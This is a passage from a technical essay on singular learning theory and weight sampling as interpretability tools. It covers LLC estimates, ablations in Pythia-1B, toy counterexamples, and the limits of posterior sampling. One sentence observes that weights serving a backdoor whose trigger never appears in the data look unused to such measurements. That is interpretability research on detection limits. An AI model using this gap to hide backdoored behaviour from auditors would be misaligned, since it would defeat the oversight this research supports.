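At step 32,000, the joint effect of ablating the heads was more than thirty times the sum of the single effects. The joint LLC estimate was 2 percent below the sum of the single estimates, which is within the estimated sampling error. By the final checkpoint, the heads had become much less interchangeable under ablation, but the gap between the joint LLC estimate and the sum had widened to 5.8 percent.

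The quadratic formula predicts that the joint estimate cannot exceed the sum, and the final result agrees. But the settings made any other outcome unlikely. With r = 0.1 and τ = 1,000, τr² is only 10, so the estimates nearly follow the Fisher trace, which adds exactly across components even when their directions overlap. A joint estimate at a higher inverse temperature would be a better test of redundancy. Over training, changes in the summed Fisher traces tracked changes in the summed single ablations (0.71) but not in the joint ablation (0.03).

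The researchers also looked for interactions between pairs of components. They slightly scaled the outputs of two components together and measured the part of the response that no combination of the two separate responses could reproduce. They compared this interaction curvature with the extra effect of ablating both components together, after removing what the Fisher matrix and the training trend could explain. For 43 pairs from the circuit, the median correlation was between 0.14 and 0.16 on three new sets of strings. For 43 matched pairs, mostly from outside the circuit, it was about 0.05.

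The result held on all three sets, so it is probably real, but it is weak. Twenty-eight of the circuit pairs are pairs of layer-0 heads, so the evidence comes largely from one group. The researchers measured the interaction by scaling outputs, so the result doesn't show that a posterior over all the weights would reveal the interaction.

### Whether sampling added anything to curvature

In this experiment, posterior sampling added almost nothing to curvature as a guide to the circuit. At the final checkpoint, the Metropolis estimates gave almost the same ranking of components as the Fisher trace, with a correlation of 0.997. The equal-noise control agreed even more closely with the Fisher trace in its own coordinates. The improvement from 0.64 to 0.86 therefore came from measuring curvature differently and did not require a posterior.

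The quartic coefficient B is new information in that the Fisher matrix does not determine it, but B was a poor guide to a component's role. After the researchers accounted for the Fisher trace and the general trends, B's median correlation with ablation was −0.24 for levels and −0.07 for changes between checkpoints.

B correlated more strongly, at 0.50, with the results of a separate SGLD sweep over all components. The sweep used much weaker settings, with nβ = 1.77 and γ between 0.012 and 0.1, and its chains moved far outside the region. With all weights free to move, the loss at the final checkpoint rose from 1.38 to 10.56 nats, almost the 10.83 nats from guessing uniformly among all tokens, so these samples describe a network that has lost nearly all its predictive ability more than they describe the trained one.

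The sweep still contained some information about development. As the network learned to represent the distance back to the latest unmatched opening bracket, the SGLD estimates for individual components tended to rise. The median correlation was 0.46 after controlling for task loss, weight size and training step. Between neighbouring checkpoints it was only 0.02, so the estimates tracked the broad course of learning but not its individual steps.

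The strict region favours curvature to some extent, because any smooth loss looks quadratic close enough to a minimum. Further out, the quadratic approximation can be much less accurate. At step 2,000 and r = 0.4, the estimate for the layer-2 MLP was 44 percent above its quadratic approximation. The MLP chains had also left the region at that distance, so the extra information described a network whose predictions had changed. A looser limit might be reasonable for some purposes, but a researcher would have to justify it and show that the mechanism of interest was still intact.

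Ji and colleagues tested one model on one synthetic task, using average losses rather than the covariances that susceptibilities use, so their negative result does not carry over to susceptibilities. It does suggest a control, which is to compute the same covariances from a Gaussian with the measured Fisher matrix, inside the same region, and check whether posterior samples predict interventions better than the Gaussian does.

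## What sampling the weights cannot show

Better samplers and stricter controls could settle some of the doubts about Pythia-1B, but other limits would remain even with exact samples from the local posterior. The method measures only the losses of slightly altered copies of a network, so it cannot detect properties that don't affect those losses or distinguish between different properties that affect them in the same way.

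### Information that the output does not use

Suppose a network has inputs x₁ and x₂ and two activations, h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = a x₂. Its output is h₁ + c h₂, the correct output is x₁, and training has ended at a = 1 and c = 0. Recording h₂ then gives x₂ exactly. But because c is zero, changing a has no effect on the output. If a alone is the component, its refined LLC and all its susceptibilities are zero, just as they would be if h₂ contained no information.

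If c can also vary, the average squared error is a²c², assuming that x₂ has an average square of 1. The samples then show that c must stay near zero. But replacing x₂ with random noise of the same size would restrict c in the same way, so the measurement cannot reveal what h₂ contains.

Trained networks also contain information that their outputs barely depend on. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) studies two-layer transformers trained to match nested brackets. On the harder versions of the task, a linear probe (a simple function fitted to the activations) predicted the number of open brackets with a correlation of 0.67, but removing the directions the probe used did not lower accuracy. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage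 points, while blocking a random link lowered it by 1.4. However, further interventions suggested that the attention mechanism does use the probe's directions to determine where to attend.

A probe can even succeed on an untrained network. Ji and colleagues decoded bracket depth from Pythia-1B at initialization, with an R² of 0.864. Conversely, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in vision transformers that count objects, replacing certain middle-layer activations changed the answer even though probes recovered little about the count from them. Weight sampling is suited to finding what the output depends on, so a researcher has to examine a network's activations to learn what else it represents.

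### Different mechanisms with the same outputs

Suppose two activations, h₁ and h₂, both equal the input x, which has an average square of 1, and the output is c₁h₁ + c₂h₂. One network has weights (c₁, c₂) = (1, 0) and another has (½, ½), so both correctly output x. If we change the two weights by small amounts u and v, the loss (half the average squared error) is ½(u + v)² in either network. The two local posteriors therefore have the same shape, and every average or covariance of the losses is the same. But setting h₁ to zero raises the loss by ½ in the first network and by only ⅛ in the second.

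Sampling a larger component would distinguish the two networks. If h₂ = w₂x, changing w₂ alone has no effect in the first network, because c₂ is zero, but raises the loss in the second.

*The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a stronger result for experiments that only set inputs and record outputs. The paper constructs a recurrent network of four noisy units and a feed-forward chain whose outputs follow the same probabilities at a chosen delay. No number of such trials can distinguish the two, but recording one interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. The problem also arises in trained models. In two training runs of one language model that differed only in random seed, one run carried the answer to a task in one attention head and the other carried it in five, with accuracies of 99 and 97 percent respectively.

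This theorem does not apply to weight sampling, because weight sampling records the outputs of altered networks. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) shows how much this can help, using a universal Turing machine that sometimes misreads the program it is running. For entry i of the program and input x, let g_i(x) be the number of single misreadings of that entry that make the answer wrong. Near a correct program, a function with the same local geometry as the loss has second derivatives equal to 2E[g_i(x) g_j(x)], where E is the average over inputs.

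Two programs might give the same answers on two equally common inputs but use their entries differently. In the first program, entry 1 matters only for one input and entry 2 only for the other, and each entry has one harmful misreading. The matrix E[g_i g_j] has ½ on the diagonal and zero elsewhere, so the loss curves in two independent directions. In the second program, both entries matter for both inputs. Every element of the matrix is 1, so the loss curves in only one direction. The posterior can therefore distinguish programs that no test of their answers could separate, as it did in the experiments on small Turing machines. It does not always do so, and the networks with weights (1, 0) and (½, ½) are a counterexample.

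Measuring curvature alone also cannot show how changing one component alters the effect of changing another. Ji and colleagues prove that two models can differ in this way yet make the same predictions and have the same Fisher matrix. If a and b are the changes to the two components, one can add a term proportional to ab to the model's output scores. This term is zero whenever either change is zero, so it leaves the predictions and all first derivatives at the original weights unchanged.

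### Constraints and effect sizes

The LLC measures how the loss restricts the weights, which is different from how much a component contributes. In an example from Ji and colleagues, a model outputs a Gaussian distribution with mean sθ and variance 1, and the trained value of θ is 1. The KL divergence from the trained model is

K(θ) = ½ s² (θ − 1)².

This is quadratic for every nonzero s, so the LLC is always ½. Setting θ to zero costs s²/2, which can be as small or as large as one likes:

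| s | Exact LLC | Estimate with nβ = 30 and γ = 1 | Cost of setting θ to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.115 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.484 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 50 |

The finite estimate reflects the effect size when the curvature is low. But between s = 1 and s = 10, the estimate rises by only about 3 percent while the effect of removal grows a hundredfold.

Knowing the curvature s² would not be enough either. If the trained value of θ were 2, K would have the same curvature around it, but setting θ to zero would increase K by four times as much. The gain Fisher avoids this problem because it scales the component's whole output, which depends on both s and θ. The LLC also has no sign, so it cannot show whether removing a component would make the predictions better or worse.

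### Backups

Suppose that either of two parts of a network can produce the answer alone. Let their strengths be a and b, and let the output be

f = a + b − ab.

In the trained network a = b = 1, so f = 1. Removing either part leaves f at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. With u = a − 1 and v = b − 1, the squared error is u²v², the loss for which each weight alone has an LLC of 0 and the two together have an LLC of ½. Ablating or sampling the parts one at a time would therefore suggest that neither matters.

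Sampling u and v together reveals the dependence between them. With nβ = 30 and γ = 1, the joint estimate is about 0.32. The covariance of u and v is zero by symmetry, but the covariance of u² and v² is about −0.11, because one part can usually move far from its trained value only while the other stays close to its own. Comparing separate and joint measurements can therefore distinguish backups from weights that share a single constraint, as in (u + v)², where neither weight looks irrelevant when sampled alone.

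Choosing which parts to sample together is difficult. If three components back each other up, every pair of them would also appear irrelevant. The 144 components of Pythia-1B form 10,296 pairs and about 487,000 triples. Sampling the whole network includes every interaction but does not show which components produce each one. Even a well-chosen group can give an uninformative result if the settings are unsuitable, as the first-layer heads of Pythia-1B did.

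Backups may be common in trained networks. Murfet told Filan that Bayesian learning can favour error-tolerant solutions over shorter but more fragile ones, and speculated that this might be why some attention heads take over when others fail.

### The dataset and the temperature

Every measurement also depends on the data. Ji and colleagues describe a component whose output is a·m + b·g, where m depends on the position in the text and g on the context. In synthetic data where g is always zero, b has no effect, so it appears unused.

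Now suppose that g is 1 for a fraction p of the inputs and 0 for the rest, and that the output again has variance 1. Changing b by u then raises the loss by ½pu² on average. The exact LLC for b is ½ whenever p is above zero, but with nβ = 30 and γ = 1, the estimate is 0.47 for p = 50 percent, 0.115 for p = 1 percent and 0 for p = 0. In the extreme case of a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the dataset, the weights that serve only the backdoor look unused, however accurate the sampling is.

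An LLC estimate describes the loss at a scale set by the inverse temperature, so it can be correct at that scale and still differ from the exact LLC. For example, in the loss w⁴ + 0.0001w², the quadratic term is larger very close to zero, so the exact LLC is ½. But at nβ = 1,000 and without localization, typical samples lie about 0.1 from zero, where the quartic term is about a hundred times larger than the quadratic one. The estimate is therefore close to ¼, and it approaches ½ only when nβ is well above 100 million.

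The essay *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* bases a broader criticism on this fragility. It argues that small approximation errors remove most exact degeneracy from realistic networks, and that reaching the theory's limit could require a number of training examples exponential in the number of weights. It gives the example of a matrix whose singular values decline gradually, like those of trained weight matrices. No clear gap separates the small values from the large ones, so a theory that treats the small ones as zero predicts the wrong behaviour at realistic amounts of data.

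The essay nevertheless praises the susceptibility experiments because they do not depend on this limit. The identity between a susceptibility and a covariance holds at any temperature. The criticism applies mainly when researchers present a finite estimate as the exact LLC, or attribute a result to a singularity without showing that it matters at the scale of their samples.

### Covariances and algorithms

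Even a complete set of covariances may not identify an algorithm. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a, then by b, then by c, and that all three weights are 1 after training. Its output is abc·x, which stays the same if we swap the values of any two weights. The local posterior has the same symmetry, so no average or covariance of the losses can reveal which multiplication comes first. Recording the activations would reveal the order, because changing a affects all three intermediate results, while changing c affects only the last.

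Direct tests of a circuit can also fail to determine which algorithm it uses. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes a small network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, that computes the exclusive-or of its inputs perfectly. The study found perfect implementations of two incompatible candidate algorithms in the network. Choosing between them requires a stricter standard for what counts as an explanation. Weight sampling could contribute to that standard if the two algorithms imply different covariances, but someone has to propose the algorithms and derive those covariances first.

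### Training by gradient descent

Another objection to the Bayesian theory is that networks learn by gradient descent, which does not sample from a posterior. The loss (u + v)² shows the difference. Its gradients with respect to u and v are always equal, so gradient descent never changes u − v. A run that starts at (1, 0) ends at (0.5, −0.5), and one that starts at (3, 0) ends at (1.5, −1.5). A Bayesian posterior would spread over the whole line of solutions, u + v = 0, in proportion to the prior, regardless of where a run started.

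In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse (2023) questioned whether the theory explains why neural networks generalise well to new data. Skalse constructed a polynomial model that satisfies the theory's assumptions but favours an intuitively less plausible polynomial over a simpler one. In the discussion that followed, Murfet agreed that the theory does not yet explain why neural networks in particular generalise well, and thought the gap between Bayesian learning and gradient descent was probably larger than Skalse believed.

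Another commenter argued that this gap matters more than many people realise, citing networks that sometimes memorise modular addition instead of learning a general rule. Skalse replied that a posterior also gives memorising solutions some probability, so occasional memorisation proves little. The relevant test would be whether training finds memorising solutions about as often as the posterior predicts.

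People usually defend weight sampling by treating the local posterior as a tool for measuring the loss around a given checkpoint. In the example, one can sample around (½, −½) and find that the loss is flat along one direction and steep along the other, without assuming anything about how training reached that point. Murfet told Filan that the LLC likewise makes sense as a description of how the loss responds to changes in the weights, whether or not gradient descent resembles Bayesian learning.

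This is a good answer for some claims but not for others:

| Claim | Does the defence cover it? |
|---|---|
| On this dataset, one head tolerates larger weight changes than another | Yes |
| The losses on two tokens rise and fall together near this checkpoint | Yes |
| The LLC estimate rose between two checkpoints | Yes, although the sampler's accuracy may also have changed |
| Training chose a solution because its free energy was lower | No |
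| Reweighting the data will change the next network as predicted | No |
| Two checkpoints will respond alike to further training | No |

Claims about why training reached a particular solution need evidence from training itself. Murfet said that gradient descent seemed to follow the posterior in the toy model of superposition, but called the general case very unclear. Murfet considers the comparison more plausible when the possible solutions are similar than when they lie far apart in the space of weights, where the outcome depends on the whole path of training. For reweighted data, the retraining experiments provide direct evidence, but only for the networks and interventions tested.

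Predicting how a network will respond to further training is hard. Truong measured fifteen properties of the weights, activations and optimiser in small transformers learning modular addition. Within a training run, these properties helped predict how a checkpoint would respond to a temporary increase in weight decay. Truong then used them to match checkpoints from different runs that should respond alike. The matches appeared 16.1 percent better than those based on loss and weight size, but 30 percent of placebo tests, which shuffled the additional information between runs, did at least as well. The fifteen properties did not include posterior covariances, so whether those would do better is an open question.
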